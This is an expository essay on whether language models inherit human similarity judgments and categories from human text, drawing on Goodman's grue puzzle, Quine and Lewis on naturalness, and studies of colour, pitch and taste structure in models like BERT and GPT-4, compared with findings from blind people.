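# Whether language models inherit human similarity and categories from human text

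## What human-relative naturalness is and how inheritance can be tested

People find some groupings much easier to make than others. Green things seem to belong together, and so do tigers, but things that are either tigers or teaspoons don't, even though such a class is logically possible. Philosophers call a property *natural* to the degree that it marks a real or fitting similarity among the things that have it. The opposite of "natural" in this sense is "arbitrary", not "artificial". Part of a property's naturalness may be independent of observers. *Human-relative naturalness* is the part that depends on human senses, biases and interests, so a different kind of creature could rank the same properties differently.

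Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, make it possible to test this by experiment. A language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. Many current systems also process images, but a model trained only on text has received no images or sounds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models trained largely on text still reproduced well-known patterns in how people arrange colours and musical pitches. The models may have inherited these patterns from the people who wrote the text. To test that, we first have to say what a model might inherit from people, and the usual starting point is a puzzle about emeralds.

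### Green and grue

In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald examined so far is green and was observed before t, so it is also grue. Judged by the number of instances alone, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. The two generalizations differ only about emeralds first observed after t, which would be green if the first is true and blue if the second is true. Everyone expects them to be green. Extending a property or category from known cases to new ones is called *projection*, and Goodman's problem is to explain why people project "green" and not "grue".

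Whether "green" looks simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts from. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, goes over Goodman's argument for this. We define "grue" using a date, t, and "green" without one. *Bleen* means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

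Goodman's own explanation was *entrenchment*. People have long made, relied on and passed on generalisations that use "green", but not "grue". On this view, the preference for "green" rests only on past practice. Buckner calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the practice may reflect a historical accident.

W. V. O. Quine argued in 1969 that a learner who treated all stimuli as equally alike could never form a habit, because no new case would count as another of the same kind. Some standard of similarity must therefore come before learning. In Quine's example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will afterwards respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The animal already has a spacing of qualities in which pink is nearer to red than blue is. Philosophers often call this a *quality space*. Evolution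 explains why the human spacing works as well as it does. Ancestors who found green things alike made useful predictions about food and shelter, while those with a grue-like sense of similarity would have done worse.

Quine thought that people's innate sense of similarity changes as they mature. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says it "even turns multiple" and eventually gives way to standards from theoretical science. This complicates any comparison with a machine, because an adult has more than one answer to whether a whale is like a fish. The blogger thought Quine was only roughly right, and suggested that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves.

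The philosopher David Lewis argued, in work published from 1983 onward, that green is more natural than grue because of the properties themselves, and would be so even if no intelligent creature had ever lived. He expected physics to identify the perfectly natural properties, and he ranked every other property by how short and simple its definition is in terms of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* records an objection from Theodore Sider: green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, in which case Lewis's measure would count them as equally natural. Other critics hold that the whole ranking projects human concerns onto a world that has no such order. Quine at times seemed close to this view. In a note quoted by Hubálek (2025), he described similarity as "projected on the world from our associations", although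 he also allowed that relative similarity is objective.

### Natural for whom

Colour shows how objective naturalness differs from human-relative naturalness. Electric charge affects how bodies attract or repel each other, whoever measures it, and it appears in basic laws. Green has neither role. The surfaces that people call green reflect many different mixtures of wavelengths, and what unites them is largely the effect of those mixtures on the receptors in a human eye. An animal with other receptors could split the green things into two groups or merge some of them with the yellow ones. The exact boundary of green therefore depends on human vision, although grue would be a poor category for any creature. People nevertheless project green confidently and successfully. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* draws the same contrast and concludes, somewhat tentatively,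 that the naturalness that makes a property easy to project differs from the naturalness that interests metaphysicians.

Lewis gave naturalness many roles, including in theories of similarity, laws and meaning. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne recommend asking how many of those roles any single ranking of properties can fill.

The role of naturalness in the theory of meaning is known as *reference magnetism*, the thesis that words tend to refer to the more natural of the meanings that fit their use. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, illustrates it with "tiger", which might stand for tigers or for animals that look like tigers from a distance. What speakers say about tigers fits both readings fairly well, but according to the thesis the word refers to tigers because being a tiger is the more natural property. In Lewis's simple version, an interpretation of a language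 is scored on how well it makes true the sentences that speakers are firmly disposed to assert, and on how natural the meanings it assigns to words are, which Lewis called eligibility. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between the two. Lewis offered this in reply to Hilary Putnam's argument that use alone does little to settle what words refer to. Schwarz and Weatherson both doubt that it was Lewis's considered theory. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness affects meaning only through what it is reasonable for a speaker to believe, and the relevant kind of naturalness is then the kind that governs projection, which colours have to a high degree. If so, human-relative naturalness could help fix what human words refer to.

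Entrenchment leaves a written trace, unlike an innate quality space or an objective ranking of properties. Each time someone writes that green tomatoes are unripe or that a green light means go, they add to the record of "green" in successful generalisations, whereas "grue" appears mostly in philosophy. A program that learns which words follow which therefore has direct access to what Goodman thought explained our preference for "green" over "grue", and it can use this without vision or an evolutionary history.

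There is evidence that past usage affects models even where it should not. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is much more common in text. Frequency is a cruder measure than entrenchment, which concerns a word's record in generalisations, so the result shows only that a model can absorb the raw material for entrenchment. Human text also carries indirect traces of the innate spacing, because its writers compared colours according to what looked similar to human eyes.

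### Three claims and a rival explanation

Whether a model has inherited human naturalness depends on several claims, and a model could satisfy one of the following without the others.

1. The similarity claim: the model reproduces human judgments of which things are alike and how much.
2. The projection claim: given a few instances of a new category, the model extends it to the same further cases as people would.
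3. The reference claim: the model's words refer to what ours refer to.

A model that had absorbed many descriptions of the colour wheel might give excellent similarity ratings by something close to recall, and still extend an invented colour word in a way that no person would. Even in theory, similarities don't determine how far a category should extend. One way to define a natural class from similarities is to require that it be *convex*, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. This rules out grue, which includes some green things and some blue ones but leaves out much that lies between them. But many convex regions can contain the same three examples.

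Two speakers can use a word to refer to the same thing even if they judge similarity and sort samples differently. A colour-blind speaker of English judges some reds and greens to be much alike and sorts new samples accordingly, but the speaker's word "green" still refers to green, which is why the speaker can be wrong about a particular sock. Even if a model's similarity judgments matched people's perfectly, it might still be unclear whether its words refer to anything.

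Even if a model's similarity judgments match people's, the model may not have inherited them. Lions and tigers share ancestry, anatomy and habits, so any learner with enough information about animals might place them close together. On this rival explanation, the structure of the world produced the same similarity pattern in both people and the model, and human text only supplied the model with facts about the world. Results from systems trained without human text are direct evidence of how much this explanation can account for.

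Some of Buckner's material counts against a strong form of the rival view, that any learner that successfully predicts the same world must group things as people do. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image classifier, a neural network that labels pictures, then labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first attributed such failures to noise that the networks had memorised. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on altered images of this kind and found that they classified ordinary new photographs well. The features behind the errors were therefore predictive features of real images that people cannot see. These features are projectible in Goodman's terms but unnatural in Quine's, because they have no place in the human quality space.

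Buckner cautions that some of these features may be artifacts of the method, as lens flare is an artifact of cameras, and that artifacts can also be useful for prediction. He also cautions that the way the networks classified images was not wholly foreign to people. When Zhou and Firestone showed participants nonsense images that networks had labelled with confidence, the participants guessed the networks' labels at rates well above chance. A fair test of inheritance needs cases in which sorting by human similarity and sorting by the structure of the world would group things differently.

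### Measuring a similarity structure

Psychologists have compared people's similarity judgments for decades, and Ku and colleagues point out that the same procedure works on a language model. The experimenter chooses a domain, such as colours, and presents its members two at a time with a question like "how similar are the two colors?" and a numerical scale. The question is deliberately vague, so that the answers show which kinds of similarity the participant finds important. For a model, the prompt contains the colours as words or codes, and the experimenter may average over repeated answers instead of over participants, as is done with people.

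The averages go into a *similarity matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every item and a score in each cell. A matrix for four items has sixteen cells. Four compare an item with itself, and the other twelve contain every pair twice, so there are six scores to collect. For n items, the number of scores to collect is n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for a hundred items.

The table below gives an example with four colours, using invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants are split at random into two halves, A and B. The last column gives the distance in nanometres between the typical wavelengths of the two colours, taking red as 650, yellow as 580, green as 520 and violet as 410.

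| Pair | People, half A | People, half B | People, average | Model | Wavelength gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| red–green | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 130 |
| red–violet | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| yellow–green | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 60 |
| yellow–violet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 170 |
| green–violet | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 110 |

*Agreement with human judgments* is the statistical match between the people's column and the model's. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and asks whether pairs that score above average in one column also do so in the other:

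r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Both columns have a mean of 4. Subtracting it leaves 1, −2, 2, 2, −3, 0 for the people and 1, −1, 1, 3, −3, −1 for the model. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair gives 1, 2, 2, 6, 9 and 0, which add up to 20. The squares in each list add up to 22. So r = 20/22, or about 0.91.

Whether 0.91 is high depends on how well people agree among themselves. *Split-half reliability* measures this by correlating half A with half B, which here gives 0.85. Half a group yields noisier averages than a whole one, so researchers often apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate how well two groups of the full size would agree. Here the corrected value is 0.92, so the imaginary model predicts these people almost as well as a second group of people would. If the reliability had been 0.5, researchers could not have told whether a model's middling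 score came from a poor match or from unreliable human data.

The wavelength column tests the rival explanation. If a smaller gap in wavelength counts as greater similarity, wavelength correlates with people's ratings at only 0.14. The correlation is low mostly because people find red and violet rather alike, although they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Wavelength places colours along a line, while people's ratings bend that line towards a circle. A model that also puts red near violet has picked up something that wavelength alone does not contain. The invented model correlates at 0.37 with wavelength and 0.91 with people. Another physical measure might still fit better, and six pairs are too few to support a strong conclusion.

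People use numerical scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5, and ties are common. The *odd-one-out* task avoids both problems by showing three items and asking which belongs least. Choosing violet from yellow, green and violet means that yellow and green are the closest pair. In the table, the people's average ratings and the model's imply the same choice for three of the four possible triplets. For the fourth, red, yellow and violet, the people's averages make yellow the odd one out, while the model's ratings tie at 5 for red–yellow and red–violet, and only a forced choice would break the tie. However, a hundred items make 161,700 triplets, so researchers must work from a sample.

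A matrix is also hard to read by eye. *Multidimensional scaling* turns it into a map in which similar items lie close together, which makes the circle of colours visible. Such a map assumes that dissimilarity behaves like distance. For example, it must be the same in both directions, and a detour must never be shorter than the direct route. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments break these rules. Two matrices can therefore agree well after averaging even if people and the model differ in ways that the averaging removed.

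Similarity ratings are evidence about which properties a person or a model treats as natural, but they don't directly show how those properties rank in naturalness. The simplest proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures the dissimilarity of two things by adding up the naturalness of every property that one has and the other lacks. This gives odd results for triangles. A triangle with one side 1% longer than the others may come out more similar to a triangle with that side 10% longer than to an equilateral triangle, because being equilateral is a very natural property that only the equilateral triangle has.

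### The stages of training

A model's ratings are also evidence of different things at different stages of its training. Before training, a separate program splits text into *tokens*, which are common strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word or a long number is split into several. The model receives each token as an arbitrary identifier, so it must learn from scratch that "red" is related to "crimson". Tokens can also produce a *model-specific grouping*, which is a similarity that people do not share and that the model treats as important because of its own tokens, weights or training.

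A *base model* is the product of the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to continue documents, but it does not reliably answer questions. To get ratings from it, experimenters typically write out a few rated pairs and let the model continue the list.

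All later training is called *post-training*. *Instruction tuning* continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies, some written by people and some by other models. It turns a system that continues documents into one that answers requests. Any change it makes to the similarity structure would be a side effect, since the training does not target similarity.

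*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model generates several replies to the same request, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the scores come from people's preferences among replies, or from a second model that predicts those preferences, human judgment still influences the wording. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable reward* (RLVR), the score depends only on whether the final answer can be verified as correct, as with a sum or a computer program that passes its tests. The score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning that led to the answer is in ordinary English, so the model's wording or word meanings can move away from human usage, which is called *language drift*.

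Post-training can change a model's answers without changing its underlying associations. Ku and colleagues describe how GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when researchers asked it outright whether women are poor at management. But when they gave it words such as "home", "office", "wedding" and "salary" to assign to either Julia or Ben, it often gave Julia the home and the wedding and Ben the office and the salary. A drop in agreement with human judgments after post-training could likewise come from a change in how the model answers. To test whether the similarity structure itself has changed, researchers need an indirect measure, such as odd-one-out choices, alongside the ratings, taken from the same model before and after post-training.

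## Colour and pitch: sensory structure recovered from text

Colour is a hard test of the similarity claim because wavelengths lie along a line, but people's similarity judgments arrange colours in a circle. Violet light of 430 nanometres has nothing special in common with red light of 670, yet violet looks slightly red to people, and mixing light from the two ends of the spectrum produces a range of purples that connects them. The circle comes from the way the eye's three kinds of colour receptor, and the nerve cells behind them, combine their signals.

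If a model arranges colours in a circle, the pattern must have come from people, either through the text the model learned from or through the way the experimenter described the colours in the prompt. Only the first would be inheritance from human text.

### Colour words inside text-only models

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and recomputes the list in successive steps called *layers*. Researchers can treat words with similar lists as similar for the model, and so build a similarity matrix without prompting the model for similarity ratings. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did this with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). These three models had learned from text by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones.

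The human data came from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour chips. The researchers kept the 18 most common colour terms and assigned each one the average CIELAB position of the chips that people had called by that name. CIELAB is a colour space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, designed so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The models received only the colour words, alone or in sentences, without these positions or any other colour code.

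Eighteen terms make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues compared the models' matrices with the CIELAB matrix using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which depends only on the order of the similarities. Take any two pairs, such as red–orange and red–blue, and check whether the model and CIELAB make the same one more similar. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

With words in sentences from the web, BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.26 and ELECTRA's reached 0.25. A τ of 0.26 means that BERT matched CIELAB on about 63% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours' positions, the correlations were no longer significant. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33 with words shown in isolation, but the average over layers was close to zero in that setting, so the 0.33 may be partly due to chance.

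Very simple methods recovered part of the same structure. A baseline that recorded how much more often than chance each colour word occurred within three words of every other word scored 0.17. An older method called fastText, which gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, almost as much as BERT. So a good part of what these models had learned about colour was in which words appear near colour words. When the researchers put the colour words into uniform template sentences, the score rose from 0.08 for the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 for the largest.

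In a second test, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a chip's three CIELAB coordinates from the embeddings of the names people had given it. The formula explained about three quarters of the variation, after subtracting its score on randomly reassigned colours, but the co-occurrence counts also scored above 0.7. The test appears to have split the data by chip and not by word, in which case the formula had already been fitted to other chips called "green" before it was tested on a new one. Even arbitrary lists of numbers would do fairly well under those conditions, as long as each word had its own list. The rank correlation is therefore better evidence about similarity, even though τ was only 0.26.

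The results for "violet" bear on the circle. In both CIELAB and BERT, its nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange, while aqua was among the colours furthest away. On the line of wavelengths, aqua is much closer to violet than orange is. Olive was also among the furthest colours, which counts against the explanation that violet, lavender, pink and orange are close because they are all names of plants.

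How well a colour word's embedding matched CIELAB depended on how people use the word. The match was worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better for words that people use more often as ordinary adjectives and with a wider variety of nouns. Sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" gave no measurable advantage, although one might expect them to be the most informative. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds more often cool.

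The match depends on fairly plain vocabulary. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) repeated the comparison with nearly a million colour names invented by users of a website, such as "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple". The match was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. But the same models did well at filling in the missing comparison between two names, for example that "rotten meat red" is *darker* than "ripe red pepper". They could relate two descriptions even where no simple formula mapped the descriptions to positions in colour space.

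### Ratings for six senses

Researchers can ask newer models for similarity ratings directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, tones, consonants, flavours and instruments from 0 to 1. Each prompt began with a sentence about the task and three example pairs with human ratings. In the colour prompt, two shades of orange had a rating of 0.76, and red and a light blue had 0.02. The same three examples appeared every time, so the colour prompts included 3 of the 91 human ratings for the 14 colours. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them and correlated the averages with human data.

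| Sense | Items | Form in the prompt | Highest correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 14 colours | hex code | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | name | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | name | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

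For loudness and taste, the human data were records of mistakes, not ratings. If people often take one flavour for another, the two count as similar. With p(xy) for the probability of taking x for y, the similarity is

s = √( p(xy) · p(yx) / ( p(xx) · p(yy) ) )

If people mistake x for y 20% of the time and y for x 5% of the time, and identify each correctly 80% of the time, the similarity is 0.125.

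The three senses with high scores are the ones whose items the prompt described with numbers. For loudness, the numbers explain almost all of the result. All the tones lay between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and a model can do well by rating tones as more similar when their decibel values are closer, without having inherited anything about human hearing. For taste and timbre, the prompt contained only names such as "quinine" or "oboe", so the model had to rely on what it had learned about them.

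The lower scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the human data were. Marjieh and colleagues could calculate split-half reliability only for the two datasets they had collected themselves, and it was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 scored 0.92 and 0.57, and they concluded that it did about as well as people. That is slightly generous if the reliability figures compare two half-sized groups, because the Spearman–Brown correction would raise them to 0.95 and 0.63. A perfect model would be expected to score higher still, about 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants (the square roots of the corrected figures), because only the human side of the comparison would contain noise. By that standard, GPT-4 was close to the limit for pitch and some way below it for consonants. No reliability figure is available for timbre, so the score of 0.42 could reflect a poor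 model or noisy data.

The models may also have memorised the colour ratings, which date from 1954 and which psychologists have reprinted since. But the original stimuli were wavelengths, which the researchers converted into codes, so a model could not have copied the answers without making the same conversion. The pitch and consonant data were new.

Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images as well as text. If the images had taught it about colour, its advantage over GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 should have been largest for colour. The advantage was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for both pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants, which suggests that it came from better training on text. The colour gap also implies that the two older models averaged about 0.74 on colour without images.

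Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. The researchers added interpolated colours to fill in the circle, bringing the total to 23. The consonant map grouped sounds by where in the mouth a speaker makes them.

### Why pitch is weaker evidence

The map for pitch was a spiral. Similarity fell as notes moved apart, then rose sharply at exactly one octave (twelve semitones). Western listeners show the same pattern, hearing notes an octave apart as in some sense the same note.

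An octave is a doubling of frequency. The standard numbering of semitones is

p = 12 log₂(f / 440) + 69

so middle C, at 261.6 hertz, is note 60, and the C above it, at 523.3 hertz, is note 72. Unlike the link between red and violet, this relation has a basis in physics. A musical tone contains not only its basic frequency but also multiples of it, called harmonics. The human participants heard tones with ten such components, counting the basic frequency. Five of the ten in any note also occur in the note an octave above. A note seven semitones above shares about three, and one six semitones above shares essentially none. A creature with a quite different ear could find octaves alike because they do have a lot in common.

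The prompt also gave the frequencies as numbers, which made the doubling visible, and written music gives notes an octave apart the same letter. Physics, arithmetic and musical convention could each have produced the spiral, so it does not show which of them the model used. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves, ratios and harmonic relations, which are consistent with any of the three.

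### What a colour code gives away

The hex codes create a similar problem for the colour wheel. A hex code consists of three two-digit numbers in base 16, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. The purple #A020F0, for example, has 160 red, 32 green and 240 blue. Screens use three primary colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so a hex code already reflects human vision, unlike a neutral physical description such as a wavelength.

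Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Treat each code as a point in space and measure the straight-line distance from pure red, #FF0000:

| Colour | Red, green, blue | Distance from red |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0, 255, 0 | 361 |
| cyan | 0, 255, 255 | 442 |
| blue | 0, 0, 255 | 361 |
| purple | 160, 32, 240 | 260 |

The colours move away from red as far as cyan and then back towards it, so a program that only compared the three numbers for each colour would already arrange the spectrum in something like a circle. The correlation of 0.89 therefore can't be taken as a measure of what GPT-4 learned from text. A fair control would score this simple comparison against the same human ratings to see how much the model adds.

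Models seem to decode the numbers in hex colour codes. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, prompted small open models with these codes and listed typical continuations. For #9B081A, these included "dark red", "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is what you get by dividing the code's three numbers by 255.

A different objection is that a model may have learned the colour circle from the web's many descriptions of the colour wheel, and not from everyday talk about sunsets and traffic lights. But those descriptions also record human vision, so a model that learned the circle from a painting manual would still have inherited it from people, just more directly. It would be unclear, though, whether that model could extend the pattern to cases that no manual covers.

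The experiments with colour words avoid the hex-code problem, but any broad sample of the web still includes written colour theory. However, Abdou and colleagues' simplest baseline recovered a little of the structure using only counts of which words occurred within three words of each other, which could not capture an explanation of the colour wheel. The results with colour words are much weaker than those with hex codes. A τ of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.4, if the data are roughly bell-shaped. Some of the gap between 0.4 and 0.89 may come from the older models, the different human benchmark and the use of embeddings instead of ratings, rather than from the absence of hex codes.

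### Naming colours in English and Russian

Hex codes cannot explain one part of Marjieh and colleagues' study, even though that part used them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 standard colours and asked it, once in English and once in Russian, to choose the best name for each from a list of 15. They also showed the colours to 103 English speakers in the UK and 51 Russian speakers.

Russian divides blue between two everyday words, *siniy* for darker shades and *goluboy* for lighter ones. GPT-4 reproduced this division when prompted in Russian. *Siniy* was its most frequent answer for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. It also separated violet from lilac, with 27 and 20 colours, compared with 32 and 18 for people. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so they can't explain why the model drew a boundary in one language and not in the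 other. It must have learned the boundary in training, most plausibly from Russian text.

GPT-4's colour boundaries differed somewhat from the human ones. The researchers compared groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether to put a pair of colours together or keep it apart. The index is scaled so that random grouping scores about 0 and identical grouping scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers and 0.54 against the Russian speakers. An earlier laboratory study of English speakers scored between 0.73 and 0.75 against the new English data, despite a different procedure. In English, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for the human speakers.

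GPT-4 arranged the colours in roughly the right circle but applied the word "turquoise" to many colours that people would have called something else, which illustrates the gap between similarity and projection. People could see the coloured squares, while the model had only colour codes, so some of its errors may come from misreading the codes rather than from a different concept of turquoise.

### Newer models

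Studies from 2026 have looked for the colour circle in each layer of more recent models. Singh and Chopra used hex codes for colours with two Llama models, a Gemma model and a Qwen model, and compared each layer with the human data that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled. Colours formed only local clusters in the first layers, then a clear circle in the early-to-middle layers, which faded towards the last layers. Pitch formed a smooth arc from low to high, without the clear spiral found in the earlier study. For taste, the models matched the overall shape of the human data well but matched individual pairs poorly.

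In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested six models, one of them also trained on images, on verbal descriptions of colours and found a weaker match to CIELAB. Their measure is 1 when two similarity matrices have the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models' scores peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. The peak usually came in the earliest layers, often before the model had done anything beyond looking up each token.

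The two studies place the peak at different depths, probably because their prompts take different forms. A model has to combine several pieces of a hex code before it can identify the colour, while the word "green" is informative from the start. The fading in the last layers is less surprising given that those layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and two similar reds need not lead to the same next word.

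Descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", peaked at between 0.31 and 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at no more than 0.10. Loyola and colleagues take this as a sign that familiar colour categories carry the perceptual structure. Shared words may also offer a simpler explanation, which fits the early peak. "Bright red" and "dark red" share a word and name nearby colours, so a method that only counted shared words would match CIELAB to some extent.

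Loyola and colleagues also compared the same colours across languages. In the first layer, matrices from different languages matched one another with scores between 0.56 and 0.71, much better than any of them matched CIELAB. They conclude that the models had learned a geometry of colour *language* that is partly shared between languages, not a geometry of colour perception. This contrast may be too sharp, since the languages resemble each other partly because their speakers have similar colour vision. Loyola and colleagues treat the scores as comparisons between layers, not as absolute measures of how much perception a model has captured. There is also no human reliability figure to compare the scores with.

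All the models in these two studies were small, with at most 9 billion weights, so they give only a rough idea of what the leading systems of 2026 would do. Larger models have been tested on what colours *mean* to people. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 rated how closely 71 colours go with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with human ones. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara, 2024) reports more mixed results, using data from 12,369 Japanese participants. The participants and six models chose which of ten words best fitted each of 17 colours, in eight categories such as taste, emotion and landscape. GPT-4o, the best model, picked the most popular human answer about half the time, against 10%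 for guessing. But the similarities between colours implied by its answers correlated highly with those implied by the human answers.

So a model can agree with people about which colours are alike and still attach different words to them. GPT-4o's score of one half does not mean it did worse than an individual person would. Human answers about what a colour suggests were spread widely over the ten options, so many participants must also have missed the most popular one. Another difference is that the models' answers were much more concentrated than people's, with the newer models mostly giving one answer.

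In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human colour judgments. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, came closest to the fine detail of the human pattern. Because CLIP learned from both pictures and human language, the result does not show how much each contributed.

### What people born blind learn about colour

People who have never seen colour also have to learn about it from others, so they give some idea of how much language can pass on. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper asked people to rank all pairs of nine colours by similarity. When colour-blind participants were given only the names, their rankings produced the same colour circle as those of people with normal vision. When they were shown the actual colours, their circle collapsed along the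 line from red to green. They had evidently learned from other people that red and green are far apart, although they did not see them that way.

Participants who had been totally blind since birth did less well. Their results all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with those of the colour-blind group. One participant who could see only shades of light and dark produced results close to the normal colour circle.

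Later studies found more agreement. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite several, including Saysani and colleagues (2018), as evidence that blind and sighted adults both know which colours are similar. Blind adults know that red and orange are similar and that both differ from blue and green. Their knowledge of finer distinctions is less secure. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones to colour names. Blind participants chose much the same tones as sighted participants, but did not distinguish red from green.

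Blind people also learn colour associations that seem to depend on sight. Many share the sense that red is hot and blue is cold, according to *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025). *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. This weaker effect is roughly what one would expect if language transmits the association imperfectly.

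Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a language model because they have human brains, and some of their agreement with sighted people could come from innate structure. Shepard and Cooper leave this possibility open. A text-only model has no such structure, so its successes are in one way better evidence of what language alone contains. Its training data also contains far more language than any person could hear or read in a lifetime.

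In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' similarity matrices correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people consistently made piles of white, pink and black animals and so on, while blind participants did not. Yet sighted people agreed more about which words to use for colour than for the other properties. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people learned about colour from explicit descriptions and knew best what was easiest to describe.

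Kim and colleagues attribute this to inference. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it differs in colour from a crow. Consistent with this, blind participants' colour piles tended to follow biological kinship, while sighted participants' did not. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that the language is at fault, because sighted people's speech and writing are a poor source for the typical colours of animals. If they are right, text-only models learn from the same poor source, though from much more of it.

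When an object's purpose explains its colours, blind people do much better. Hauptman and colleagues asked people how many colours things such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual were likely to have. On average, a blind individual's answers correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted individual's. Blind participants often reasoned from what the maker wanted, for example that a children's book should catch a child's eye. Answers from a version of GPT-4 that took only text correlated with those of individual people at about 0.5, whether the people were blind or sighted.

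The researchers had matched the objects in pairs, so they could also test the differences within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy-tale book has than the manual. On these differences, GPT-4 correlated with blind people at 0.60 but with sighted people at only 0.23, which was not significant. Blind and sighted people correlated with each other at 0.51. GPT-4 was thus closer to the people who had learned about colour from language. However, Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, which conflicts with Marjieh and colleagues' account, so its answers may not reflect text alone.

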